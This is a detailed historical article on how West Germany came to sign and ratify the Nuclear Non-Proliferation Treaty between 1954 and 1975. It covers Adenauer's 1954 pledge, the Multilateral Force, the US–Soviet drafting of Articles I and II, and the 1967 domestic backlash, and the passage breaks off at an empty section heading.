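# How West Germany came to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966–1975

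## What had West Germany already renounced before the treaty?

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states that have them promise not to pass them on. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. West Germany, officially the Federal Republic of Germany, signed in November 1969 and ratified in May 1975, after years of argument with its allies, with the Soviet Union and among its own politicians. Its signature mattered more than that of any other non-nuclear state because it had the industry and physicists to build a bomb, the Nazi war was barely twenty years past, and the Soviet government wanted the treaty largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

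In October 1954, West Germany's first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its own soil. The promise was narrower than people often remember, and much of the later quarrel was about what the NPT would require beyond it.

### A divided and dependent state

The Allies occupied Germany in zones after the Second World War, and in 1949 the zones became two states: the Federal Republic in the west and the Soviet-controlled German Democratic Republic in the east. Berlin, deep inside East Germany, was also divided. No peace treaty followed. Poland and the Soviet Union held the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, about a quarter of pre-war Germany, and West Germany did not accept the new frontier as final. It also did not recognise East Germany and claimed to speak for all Germans. The United States, Britain and France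 backed that claim in the 1954 agreements that ended their occupation, and declared reunification a fundamental goal of their policy. West Germany in turn promised never to seek reunification or new borders by force.

West German conservatives watched that Western commitment closely. Alois Mertes, a Christian Democrat who later served as minister of state in the Foreign Office, feared that the Western powers would back away from it step by step, and he took the NPT as proof that they had begun, according to the historian Wolfgang Krieger's *The Germans and the Nuclear Question* (1995). American officials saw the connection too. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a background paper they prepared for the American trip to Adenauer's funeral in April 1967, now held by the National Security Archive in Washington, traced all of Bonn's difficulties with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance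 to give up access to atomic military power for ever with no sign that Moscow would relent on reunification.

West Germany could not defend itself alone. In 1954 its allies limited it to twelve army divisions, about 1,350 tactical aircraft and a light coastal navy, and its troops served under NATO command. In July 1957 Adenauer told his party's leaders that the Russians could be in Bonn within a day if they wished, and that only the American strategic bombers stood in the way. The three Western powers had tied their protection to the presence of their own soldiers on German soil in 1950, so West German leaders treated any American talk of withdrawing troops as a matter of survival.

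### The pledge of 1954

The pledge grew out of a failed plan for a European Defence Community, a common army that would absorb West German soldiers. Six West European governments had signed a treaty to create it in 1952. A British minister told Parliament in March 1954 that Article 107 of the treaty allowed members to produce atomic weapons in "strategically exposed areas" such as West Germany only with unanimous approval (Hansard 1954). The French National Assembly rejected the treaty that August. Nine governments then met in London to find another way of arming West Germany inside the Western alliance, and France insisted on tight controls.

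Adenauer broke the deadlock with a unilateral declaration dated 3 October, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955). The Federal Republic undertook "not to manufacture in its territory" any atomic, chemical or biological weapons, and accepted supervision. On 23 October, in Paris, the signatories wrote the declaration into a protocol on arms control, which took effect on 6 May 1955 as West Germany joined NATO. The deal was with the other members of the new Western European Union (Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) and did not include the Soviet Union.

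The definitions were broad in places. An atomic weapon included any part or material "especially designed for, or primarily useful in" such a weapon, and nuclear fuel covered plutonium as well as uranium enriched beyond 2.1 per cent. But the annex exempted everything that served civilian purposes or scientific and industrial research, and it covered factories only if they were "earmarked solely" for weapons. A second list barred long-range missiles, large warships and strategic bombers. The WEU could relax this list by a two-thirds vote if Bonn asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it, but there was no such procedure for atomic, biological and chemical weapons.

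When a member of Parliament asked what representations had produced the pledge, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that there had been none and that it was "a voluntary act" (Hansard). The American minutes of the London conference, however, show Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggesting to Adenauer on 1 October that Bonn give up the weapons on the old Defence Community list. The three Western powers had wanted some such restriction since 1950 but thought West Germans would be reluctant to accept a formal ban, so a declaration in Adenauer's own name suited everybody.

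Adenauer did not treat it as a great loss. In *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, the historian Hans-Peter Schwarz quotes him telling his party executive a week later that a hydrogen bomb cost ten million dollars, that West Germany plainly could not make one, and that there was not even a shadow of discrimination, since Belgium and the Netherlands had joined in the renunciation.

The WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments was responsible for checking compliance. Its inspectors had the right to enter plants and depots on demand, on the European mainland only. They were to make spot checks at irregular intervals, examining finished weapons and components but not industrial processes or civilian material. However, in December 1968, fourteen years after the pledge, the British minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that the agency was not then carrying out any checks on atomic weapons (Hansard 1968).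 He pointed instead to the inspectors of Euratom, the atomic energy community of the six Common Market states, who covered all West German nuclear activity.

### What the pledge left open

In the 1954 protocol to the Brussels Treaty, West Germany renounced only the manufacture of atomic weapons on its own territory. The text does not mention research, weapons that West Germans might help to build abroad, or weapons that an ally might give or lend them. Popular summaries tend to overstate the promise. The headnote to German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), for example, says that Bonn renounced the "development, production, and use" of atomic weapons. Adenauer spoke in similarly broad terms to the West German parliament in October 1954.

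British members of Parliament noticed the gap within weeks. In November 1954 Eden assured them that West German forces could hold atomic weapons only if the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, agreed unanimously. The Labour member Sydney Silverman then asked whether, apart from manufacture, the treaties restrained Bonn any more than they restrained other members. Eden replied that there would be complete information about everyone's armaments, without disputing the point (Hansard (1954)). Washington preferred to leave the question unsettled. American law at the time forbade exporting nuclear weapons anyway, and State Department officials tried to keep the question out of public view until the agreements had been ratified.

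Adenauer also later described the promise as conditional. In his memoirs, and earlier in talks with allied diplomats, he recalled that Dulles had come up to him in London and said that the renunciation held only *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing as they are". The phrase names a doctrine of international law under which an obligation may lapse when circumstances change fundamentally. He gave President Kennedy the same account on 21 November 1961, at a meeting where, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, Kennedy asked whether he still stood by the pledge.

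The memory is probably wrong in its details. Count Kielmansegg, the only other German in the room, wrote to Schwarz in 1989 that nobody had used the Latin phrase. He remembered Dulles thanking the chancellor and saying he understood that Adenauer would be thinking about how things might develop. Adenauer replied, in effect, that he wanted to get his twelve divisions first, and then they could talk further. Dulles smiled and left. A 1962 State Department study found no trace of the remark in the conference record either, although the note-takers had stopped writing at one point, and Dulles had died in 1959. Kielmansegg was recalling events from thirty-five years earlier, but his version fits the written record better, and in it both men still treat the question as open.

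The claim mattered because, if the pledge depended on circumstances, Bonn could tie it to the most important one, American protection. Kennedy, in turn, linked American protection to the pledge. In September 1962 he told the British defence minister that if West Germany began a weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider its guarantee to keep forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'", according to the Wilson Center, a Washington institute that publishes Cold War documents.

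### Arms talks with France and Italy, and American warheads

The gap about weapons from abroad soon became a practical concern. In January 1957 the West German defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, toured French military research sites, including one at Colomb-Béchar in Algeria, and agreed with his French counterpart to set up a small committee on joint weapons research. The British Foreign Office worried that within ten years the Germans would have a way round the WEU ban. The French defence minister said that nothing prevented the French from making restricted weapons in France under a joint agreement, testing them with the Germans in Algeria and storing them in both countries, but that atomic materials lay outside the programme. Max Isenbergh (1957), the atomic energy specialist at the American embassy in Paris, sent these reports to Washington in a memorandum, which concluded that Bonn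 might evade the ban with French connivance, though the embassy thought this unlikely.

Italy joined, and the talks went further than the French assurance suggested. Schwarz describes discreet atomic co-operation, first between two countries and then among three, which the Americans knew about. It began after the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, told Adenauer that in five years they would have to have nuclear weapons of their own. The *Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau* (1958), sent by the French ambassador in London, reports that the British representative at the WEU pressed in February 1958 to know which arms the three-country agreement covered. Charles de Gaulle returned to power that June and abruptly stopped the nuclear part. It is hard to say how far that work had got. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of an Italian *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister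 of Defense Andreotti* (1960) still mentions plans for "co-owned nuclear weapons", but an archivist's summary is weak evidence against Schwarz's account that the nuclear work ended in 1958.

American nuclear warheads came to West Germany openly. In December 1957 NATO's leaders agreed in principle to build up a stockpile for allied forces. Under the 1958 arrangement, according to declassified NATO histories described on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted (2013), the United States kept legal custody of the warheads, while the allies controlled the aircraft and missiles that would carry them in war. West Germany bought such aircraft and missiles, and in time about half of the more than 7,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe were on its territory. This did not break the 1954 pledge, since West Germans made no warheads. In May 1957, before NATO's decision, Adenauer had told his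 party's leaders that 67 per cent of West Germans opposed nuclear weapons for the army. He had little influence over the American weapons. Schwarz notes that as late as 1962 NATO's supreme commander would give him only a sketchy oral account of the warheads on West German soil. Frustration at this lay behind Bonn's interest in the Multilateral Force, an American proposal for a NATO missile fleet with mixed crews.

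### What the NPT requires

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the text, which has eleven articles.

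- Article I: nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states to get them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards (checks against the diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons) under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, and all parties export nuclear material and equipment only under such safeguards.
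- Article IV: all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to share equipment and knowledge for it.
- Article V: all parties undertake to see that non-nuclear-weapon states get any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at low cost.
- Article VI: all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.
- Article VII: groups of states remain free to create regional zones without nuclear weapons.
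- Article VIII: amendments need a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, and a conference reviews the treaty after five years.
- Article IX: any state may join, and the treaty takes effect once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty others have ratified.
- Article X: a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and after twenty-five years the parties decide how long to extend the treaty (in 1995 they made it indefinite).
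- Article XI: the English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts carry equal authority.

Article II would close the gaps in Bonn's 1954 pledge. West Germany could no longer build a bomb in France or accept one from an ally. Article X gives a written right to withdraw, but on narrower terms than Adenauer's "things standing as they are". The Soviet Union would also be a party to the new promise, whereas Bonn had made the 1954 pledge to its allies, who could release it if they chose.

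### Parties and chancellors

The conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), sat as one group in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Strauss, who led the CSU from 1961, had been minister for atomic affairs and then, until 1962, minister of defence. The centre-left Social Democratic Party (SPD) had fought against arming West German troops with nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. The small liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP) could often decide which of the larger parties governed.

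| Chancellor | Party | In office | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konrad Adenauer | CDU | 1949–1963 | CDU/CSU, mostly with the FDP |
| Ludwig Erhard | CDU | 1963–1966 | CDU/CSU and FDP |
| Kurt Georg Kiesinger | CDU | 1966–1969 | CDU/CSU and SPD (the "Grand Coalition") |
| Willy Brandt | SPD | 1969–1974 | SPD and FDP |
| Helmut Schmidt | SPD | 1974–1982 | SPD and FDP |

### Timeline, 1954–1977

- 3 October 1954: Adenauer renounces the manufacture of atomic, biological and chemical weapons on West German soil.
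- May 1955: the Paris agreements take effect and West Germany joins NATO.
- 1957–1958: France, West Germany and Italy discuss joint weapons work, until de Gaulle ends its nuclear part.
- December 1957: NATO agrees in principle on American warheads for allied forces.
- January 1963: Washington offers its allies the Multilateral Force.
- December 1966: Kiesinger forms the Grand Coalition, and NATO sets up its Nuclear Planning Group.
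- 1 July 1968: the NPT opens for signature.
- October 1969: Brandt becomes chancellor.
- 28 November 1969: West Germany signs the NPT.
- 5 March 1970: the NPT enters into force.
- 5 April 1973: Euratom and its non-nuclear members sign an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- 2 May 1975: West Germany ratifies the NPT.
- 21 February 1977: the inspection agreement enters into force.

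## Why did a shared NATO nuclear fleet give way to the treaty?

The Multilateral Force (MLF) would have fallen within one of the gaps in Adenauer's pledge, since West Germany would have co-owned an American-made arsenal with its allies. The United States proposed such an arrangement in 1960, stopped pushing for it at the end of 1964, and in the autumn of 1966 agreed with the Soviet Union on treaty language that ruled it out.

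### How the fleet would have worked

American officials told NATO's Council in December 1960 that they meant to create a multilateral force and would settle the details later. Two years later, at Nassau, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, discussed a force of bombers, submarines and tactical weapons with crews from several nations, all under NATO's supreme commander (Alberque 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*). In February 1963 Kennedy switched to surface ships, and diplomats then discussed a fleet of twenty-five, each carrying eight Polaris missiles. The members would own the fleet in common and share its cost, with Washington and Bonn each expecting to pay about 40 per cent.

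Firing the missiles would have required American consent. The rule under discussion was unanimity, which would have given a veto to the president and, in principle, to every other member. The force's draft charter also contained a "European clause", which allowed the arrangement to be revised if Europe united. American officials knew the clause would worry Moscow. In the State Department's *Draft Position Paper*, they planned to assure the Soviet government that nobody would use it to increase the number of powers that could independently decide to use nuclear weapons.

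Washington wanted the fleet partly to keep West Germany from wanting a bomb of its own. The fleet would give Bonn a greater voice in decisions on nuclear use and tie it to an alliance under American leadership. According to the background paper for Adenauer's funeral in the National Security Archive, many Christian Democrats saw the fleet as a way to recover the international standing to which they thought Germany had a claim. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard wanted the fleet enough to suggest, first in a letter to President Johnson in September 1964 and then in public, that Bonn and Washington might go ahead by themselves if the other allies could not agree. Johnson warned him against this within days. The suggestion also hurt the fleet's prospects considerably, because doubters took it as a sign that the project was mainly about Germany.

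### Who opposed it

The British had supported a shared force at Nassau, but they wanted bombers and submarines, and Kennedy's change to surface ships made them suspect he was designing it around the Germans. Harold Wilson's Labour government, elected in October 1964, disliked the idea of West German access to nuclear weapons in peacetime. France was building its own deterrent and saw the fleet as a way of strengthening American leadership in NATO while de Gaulle was pulling French forces out of the joint command. According to *N.A.T.O. May Change Nuclear Policy* (1964), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, French ministers told the Americans in December 1964 that they might consider co-ordinating the alliance's nuclear forces, but this fell far short of joining a common one.

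Joint ownership of warheads also required new legislation from Congress, because American law had kept nuclear weapons under exclusive American control since 1946. By October 1966, Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought he could not get that legislation if critics could credibly say that the shared fleet stood in the way of a non-proliferation treaty. *Non-Proliferation (1966)*, a note of his guidance for a NATO Council meeting, records his view that joint ownership of warheads was "out".

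The Soviet Union objected to having Germans on the ships, whatever the voting rule. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin* (1963), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Rusk that the United States was itself beginning the spread of nuclear weapons. He predicted that West Germany would next press to replace unanimity with majority voting, which would end the American veto. Moscow was more flexible in private. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's sharing arrangements as long as a non-proliferation treaty bound West Germany. The Polish party leader, Władysław Gomułka, protested vehemently and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. Khrushchev lost power a year later, and his successors took the harder line. In December 1964 the foreign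 minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Rusk that Moscow would regard an MLF in any form as a hostile act.

### From Johnson's order to Erhard's concession

In April 1964 Johnson still wanted agreement on the shared fleet by the end of the year, but did not want to force it on anybody. Eight countries were working on it in Paris and had stalled on legal and technical questions. On 7 December, Wilson arrived in Washington with a rival plan, the Atlantic Nuclear Force. Britain would contribute most of its bombers and its Polaris submarines, the United States at least as many submarines, and France whatever it liked. The non-nuclear allies would take part in a jointly owned element with mixed crews. *Untitled Read-Out for State Department of Johnson-Wilson Conversation* (Read, 1964) records that Johnson responded favourably on the first day of talks and left it to the British to win over Bonn.

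Johnson had concluded that the British would reject any plan the Germans accepted, and that the Germans would reject any plan the British accepted. On 17 December, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), he ordered that no American official should "press for a binding agreement" without his specific instructions. According to Alberque, Johnson leaked this guidance to a newspaper so that both Moscow and the fleet's supporters in the State Department would learn of it. Strauss, the CSU leader, later joked that the fleet had been torpedoed before it ever sailed by another that nobody had built.

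The enthusiasts carried on anyway, and for nearly two years American diplomats protected the MLF as an option in treaty drafts, though hardly anyone worked to build it. Practical efforts shifted to consultation. At the end of May 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a committee in which the allies would discuss nuclear planning. Officials began to call consultation, planning and training "software", as opposed to the "hardware" of a jointly owned force. In the spring of 1966 the British gave up on their own plan, and Johnson, persuaded by his adviser Francis Bator, told his departments to work on software.

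*North Atlantic Council meetings on Non-Proliferation*, a set of excerpts from the Council's records, shows that in July 1965 the West German representative argued that the alliance should settle its own nuclear arrangements before anyone signed a treaty. Some allies replied that the order did not matter as long as the treaty permitted a joint force. He thought this naive, because the Soviet Union would resist a joint force even more once the treaty was in force. He also insisted that Bonn wanted no national control of nuclear weapons. The British wanted to pursue the treaty and the alliance's arrangements at the same time, without deciding in advance which should be finished first. William Foster, the American disarmament negotiator, said he could not share the German concern about which came first.

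In September 1966 Erhard went to Washington, weeks before his government collapsed. He told Johnson that nobody expected a shared nuclear force any longer, provided the German people knew what say they would have in nuclear strategy.

The sequence of events suggests that the fleet plan was already close to failure when the treaty ended it. Because the allies could not agree, Johnson withdrew his support in December 1964, eight months before the United States put forward a treaty draft in Geneva. But the treaty explains why the fleet had to be given up formally, when it might otherwise have remained a vague possibility for years. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff saw the bargain as early as October 1965: Moscow might stop attacking NATO's existing arrangements if Washington gave up the fleet. The United States would be conceding something it could no longer deliver. Bonn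 would lose more, since an open option was worth having even if nobody was building the ships.

### The search for wording

The bargain had to go into Articles I and II. The main stages in the wording were these.

| Date | Draft | Key words | Effect on a joint NATO force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1965 | American, put forward in Geneva | no transfer "into the national control of any non-nuclear state" | Allowed, if the number of nuclear powers did not rise |
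| September 1965 | Soviet, put forward at the UN | no "right to participate in the ownership, control or use" | Banned, and perhaps existing arrangements with it |
| June 1966 | Rusk's, inside the US government | no "physical access to nuclear weapons" | Disputed among Rusk's own advisers |
| Autumn 1966 | Joint American–Soviet | no transfer "to any recipient whatsoever" | Banned, if the force owned or controlled warheads |

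The American draft of August 1965 was a compromise among allies. Canada had proposed a text that did not mention associations of states, which might have let any number of them control nuclear weapons. Britain's proposal seemed to allow none. Foster told the Council that under the American draft an international organisation could acquire control only if the total number of nuclear powers, national or international, stayed the same. A European force could thus have taken over British or French weapons if the country that owned them gave them up. West Germany's ambassador to NATO, Wilhelm Grewe, welcomed this, asked that the treaty leave both an Atlantic and a European nuclear force possible, and urged against weakening the draft.

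The Soviet reply worried Washington because the phrase "participate in the … use" could well describe West German pilots and missile crews, who trained to deliver American warheads in war. This concern had little to do with the MLF. Keeny thought that without a clear understanding to the contrary, the words would outlaw this existing arrangement.

The Soviets said they were worried about German "physical access" to nuclear weapons, so in June 1966 Rusk tried to break the deadlock by drafting an article that banned it. McNamara agreed on the understanding that nothing in NATO would change. But allied soldiers already transported American warheads and fixed them to their own aircraft and missiles, under American custody and with coded locks. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, pointed out that it would be hard to argue before the Senate that these soldiers had no physical access. Foster had also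 just told the Geneva conference that allies did not transport American weapons or attach them to planes. U. Alexis Johnson (1966), a senior State Department official, told Rusk in *Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* that this was untrue. A Joint Staff officer had cleared Foster's statement on the theory that a warhead was only iron and uranium until somebody armed it, which Alexis Johnson did not think was politically defensible.

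Fisher's solution was to borrow a term from American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited the "transfer" of weapons to other countries, and successive administrations had told Congress that the custody system involved no transfer unless the president decided to use the weapons in actual or imminent hostilities. A treaty that used the same word would carry the same interpretation. Fisher also wanted language that neither explicitly protected nor explicitly rejected future NATO arrangements, because each side's attempts to write its own position into the text had produced the impasse. Alexis Johnson suggested also banning the transfer of "control", to cover a case in which an ally gained a say over firing a warhead without taking possession of it. The final article rests on these two terms.

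### Three teacups in New York

Rusk and Gromyko discussed the problem at the United Nations in September 1966. Two records of their dinner on 24 September survive, and they agree closely. According to the American one, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko insisted that the treaty ban not only passing nuclear weapons *through* an alliance to West Germany but also giving them *to* the alliance, because the Germans would then have access to them as members. Rusk said the United States would not transfer the weapons, help others to make them, or delegate the right to fire them, and that this was 99 per cent of the problem.

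Foster conceded that a ban on transfers to alliances would fit American law, but he objected to it on political grounds. In the Soviet record, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), he says that such wording would "rub salt in the wound", since it would openly forbid the multilateral force. He proposed to reach the same result implicitly, by banning transfer to any recipient whatsoever. Gromyko complained that this phrase might forbid a country to transfer weapons to itself, and he wanted the ban on alliances stated outright rather than left to an agreed interpretation.

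Negotiators from both sides spent the following week on the text. The Soviets gave up the words "participate" and "access" and a ban on placing weapons on allied territory, while the Americans gave up any wording that would let an alliance own warheads. On 10 October Gromyko was still drawing Rusk a diagram in which NATO's fifteen members formed a sixteenth entity, which should not receive any transfer either. Rusk answered that he could not imagine a transfer to an alliance that was not also a transfer to its members, and that in any case there was no transfer unless the United States gave up control. By December the two governments had agreed on both articles, and Rusk showed the text to a few allied foreign ministers. Bonn had expected to be consulted first and long resented this.

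Foster's phrase "any recipient", which he had found to spare German feelings, was broader than the ban Gromyko had asked for. It included other nuclear powers, so Washington could not hand warheads to London either. A Dutch representative had complained in July 1965 that the earlier drafts did not rule this out.

### What the Americans told their allies

The draft text named neither the MLF nor any of the arrangements NATO wanted to keep. On 29 December 1966 the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, brought Rusk his Foreign Office's first legal analysis, which found that the text would close most if not all of Bonn's options, including the two-key system, the McNamara committee and a nuclear-armed united Europe. He also asked the Americans to get the Russians to commit to a common interpretation. According to the State Department's *German Concern Over Draft NPT Text* (1966), Rusk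 had "no doubt at all" that the text left those three options untouched. He even thought some version of the British plan was possible.

Knappstein returned on 13 January 1967 to question Foster and the lawyers. The State Department's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) records their exchange at length. The Americans' general rule was that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited and permitted everything else. They later condensed their replies into four questions and answers for all the allies.

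Delivery vehicles were the easiest issue. "Nuclear weapons" meant bombs and warheads, so West Germany could go on buying aircraft and missiles to carry them. Knappstein objected that nobody could use a warhead without a carrier. Fisher replied that nobody had ever called the F-104, the fighter-bomber that West German squadrons flew, a nuclear weapon, and that Moscow made no such claim for the missiles in its parades. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, said that a group of European states could own, pay for and run a common missile force so long as the warheads stayed in separate hands, as they already did in Europe. A force like the MLF was therefore still legal, but without the joint ownership of warheads that had made the MLF attractive.

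Knappstein worried that the word "indirectly" might forbid talks in NATO's planning committees. The article already barred transfer to alliances, and he asked what else the word could cover. Foster called it a term of art that gave the Soviets psychological reassurance. His general counsel, George Bunn, explained that people in Geneva had imagined absurd evasions, such as leaving a bomb in an unguarded house for somebody to take. The treaty did not restrict consultation unless it led to a transfer of weapons or of control over them.

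American warheads could stay in West Germany because the United States kept custody of them, so no transfer took place. If the warheads were transferred in wartime, the Americans said, the treaty "would no longer be controlling" once there was a decision to go to war. Knappstein saw a difficulty, since wars such as Vietnam began without a declaration and NATO had several stages of alert before any fighting. Meeker said that the treaty did not regulate the use of nuclear weapons, since the Americans had rejected the word "use" when the Soviets proposed it. Foster added that allied crews could fix warheads to their aircraft in a crisis, because the locks would still prevent firing until the president authorised it.

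### The European option

Knappstein said the most important question for his chancellor and foreign minister was whether a united Europe could one day have nuclear weapons. The Americans based their answer on the law of state succession. If Britain or France merged with its neighbours into a new federal state, that state would inherit the weapons without anyone transferring them, so Article I would not apply. The new state would need full control of defence and of foreign policy relating to external security, but it could leave domestic matters to its members.

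Knappstein was impressed but explained that this did not help him much, because Europe would unite into one state by stages over many years. He wanted to know at which stage it could have the weapons. Meeker replied that a defence community short of a federal state could not receive warheads. Rusk had suggested that the treaty's review and withdrawal clauses might together cover the years before Europe became a federal state. When Knappstein asked how, Foster said he did not know exactly what Rusk had in mind.

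Bonn had lost ground on this point since 1965. The American draft that Grewe wanted to preserve would have let an international organisation take over an existing arsenal. The final text allowed only a state to do so. Alexis Johnson had identified the one option that his wording would probably close, which was Britain handing over its whole arsenal before it merged into a united Europe. He thought this unlikely, and Fisher argued that federation was the only practical route, because neither London nor Washington would give up control of its weapons. They were probably right about the politics of the 1960s, but a right that depended on France or Britain dissolving itself into a federation was much less than Bonn had asked for.

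### Relying on Soviet silence

The Americans could not get Moscow to endorse the interpretation of the treaty they gave their allies, so they aimed for Soviet "silence, or non-contradiction", in the words of an official quoted by Alberque. Rusk feared that open Soviet disagreement would give opponents in West Germany and Italy a pretext for rejecting the treaty. On 28 April 1967 Foster gave the four questions and answers to his Soviet counterpart in Geneva, Alexei Roshchin, who took them without comment. Soviet delegates did not raise NATO's arrangements again during the negotiations. In July 1968 the American government published the answers in the Senate's hearings on the treaty.

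The ambiguity suited both governments. Moscow could tell its Polish and East German allies that it had closed every loophole, without ever having to approve of American bombs in West Germany, and Washington could tell Bonn that nothing important had changed.

The evidence that Soviet silence in 1967 meant acceptance is strong on consultation, because the Soviet record, like the American one, has Gromyko telling Rusk that he would not seek to put the subject into the treaty. It is weaker on American weapons in allied countries. Dobrynin told Foster in June 1966 that existing arrangements did not concern Moscow, but when Rusk asked Gromyko whether three Polaris submarines assigned to NATO would break the treaty, Gromyko said he did not know and that it was too early to discuss such things. The evidence is weakest on European succession. Soviet negotiators had objected in June 1966 to nuclear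 status for a European federation, and their silence in 1967 did not mean they had dropped the objection.

The question came back in 2015, when Russia accused NATO of breaching Articles I and II by training non-nuclear allies to use American weapons. Alberque, who headed NATO's arms control section at the time of writing but wrote in a personal capacity, replies that the two superpowers drafted the articles so that these arrangements could continue. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the documents support his main point. The Soviets first proposed wording that would have prohibited the arrangements, then dropped it, knowing what the Americans meant to keep.

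### The Nuclear Planning Group

In December 1966 NATO's ministers set up a Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee, open to every member, and a smaller Nuclear Planning Group to do the detailed work. West Germany had a permanent seat in the group alongside the United States and Britain. This was a real change from the sketchy briefings Adenauer had put up with. When Knappstein asked whether the group could discuss nuclear strategy, draw up contingency plans and choose targets in advance, Meeker said it definitely could.

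The Nuclear Planning Group owned no weapons, and a seat in it carried no right to fire any. In a crisis the American president would release the warheads to NATO's commander, as before. Bonn could have refused to let the fleet fire under the MLF's unanimity rule, but in the group it could only argue against a plan, which the president could still carry out. Some Christian Democrats had hoped the fleet would grow into a European force, and the group offered no such prospect. Its advantages were that it existed, that it needed no act of Congress, and that Gromyko had dropped his objection to a committee of this kind. It first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967, and the Americans used the meeting to go through their interpretations of the treaty with the allies.

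## Why did Bonn's leaders call the treaty a new Versailles?

On 11 January 1967, while American officials were still explaining the draft articles to Ambassador Knappstein in private, the West German cabinet agreed in principle not to oppose the treaty. Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported to Rusk in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) that the decision only spurred the treaty's opponents on. By mid-February senior politicians were comparing the treaty with the worst settlements that foreign powers had imposed on Germany or thought of imposing. The American embassy in Bonn reported that "raging" was not too strong a word for the debate.

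### Versailles, Morgenthau, Yalta

Franz Josef Strauss, finance minister in the Grand Coalition, called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Adenauer, by then 91, called it the Morgenthau Plan "squared". Matthias Küntzel's *Bonn und die Bombe* quotes both remarks, and Susanna Schrafstetter's *The Long Shadow of the Past* cites the *Welt am Sonntag* of 12 February 1967 for them. Küntzel also reports that Adenauer, while visiting the Spanish dictator Franco, said he hoped the Federal Republic would not sign its own death sentence.

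The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 took territory from Germany, limited its army to 100,000 men and made it pay reparations. The victors drafted it without German negotiators, so Germans called it a *Diktat*, or dictated peace, and Hitler built much of his early following on attacking it. For Strauss the name was a warning as well as a complaint. In August 1965 he had argued in the weekly *Rheinischer Merkur* that nuclear discrimination could leave Germany weak and neutral, and that a new kind of Führer might then promise the country nuclear weapons and get them. Some allied leaders shared this fear. In March 1963 Macmillan told Kennedy that if the Germans signed a test ban and a non-proliferation agreement voluntarily, alongside many other countries, no future nationalist could present the limits on their arms as "another Versailles". A few months later West German politicians called the test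 ban another Versailles, though Strauss preferred to compare it with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler. These comparisons were therefore already in use before 1967.

The Morgenthau Plan, proposed in 1944 by the American treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, would have stripped Germany of its heavy industry and made it a largely agricultural country. The Allies never carried it out. Adenauer's comparison implied that the treaty would do to nuclear technology what Morgenthau had wanted to do to steel and coal. Fritz Berg, president of the Federation of German Industry, made the point explicit in *Die Welt* on 20 February, saying that unless the treaty changed, one could calculate when West Germany would sink to the level of an agrarian state.

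"Super-Yalta" is harder to trace. At Yalta, in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled much of the post-war order in Europe without the countries concerned, and the name came to stand for any such bargain. Hughes attributes the phrase to Strauss and seems to connect it with a letter Strauss wrote to Kiesinger in mid-February. But in *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1967), dated 15 February, Strauss complains of a "super-cartel of the world powers" and does not mention Yalta. Hughes may have combined two remarks or had a different letter in mind. Schrafstetter writes that the Yalta comparison began in France and that many people used it, so Strauss probably did not invent it.

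Kiesinger's phrase is the best documented. On 27 February he complained to journalists of "atomic complicity" (*atomares Komplizentum*) between Washington and Moscow, and said that NATO was being hollowed out. He later said he had done so deliberately. "Complicity" implies partnership in a crime, and the remark reportedly sent Johnson into a rage. Kiesinger named no historical precedent, but the suspicion was an old one in his party. In 1953 Adenauer had said that Potsdam, the victors' conference of 1945, meant to Germans "Let us agree among ourselves at Germany's expense."

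### The campaign and its uses

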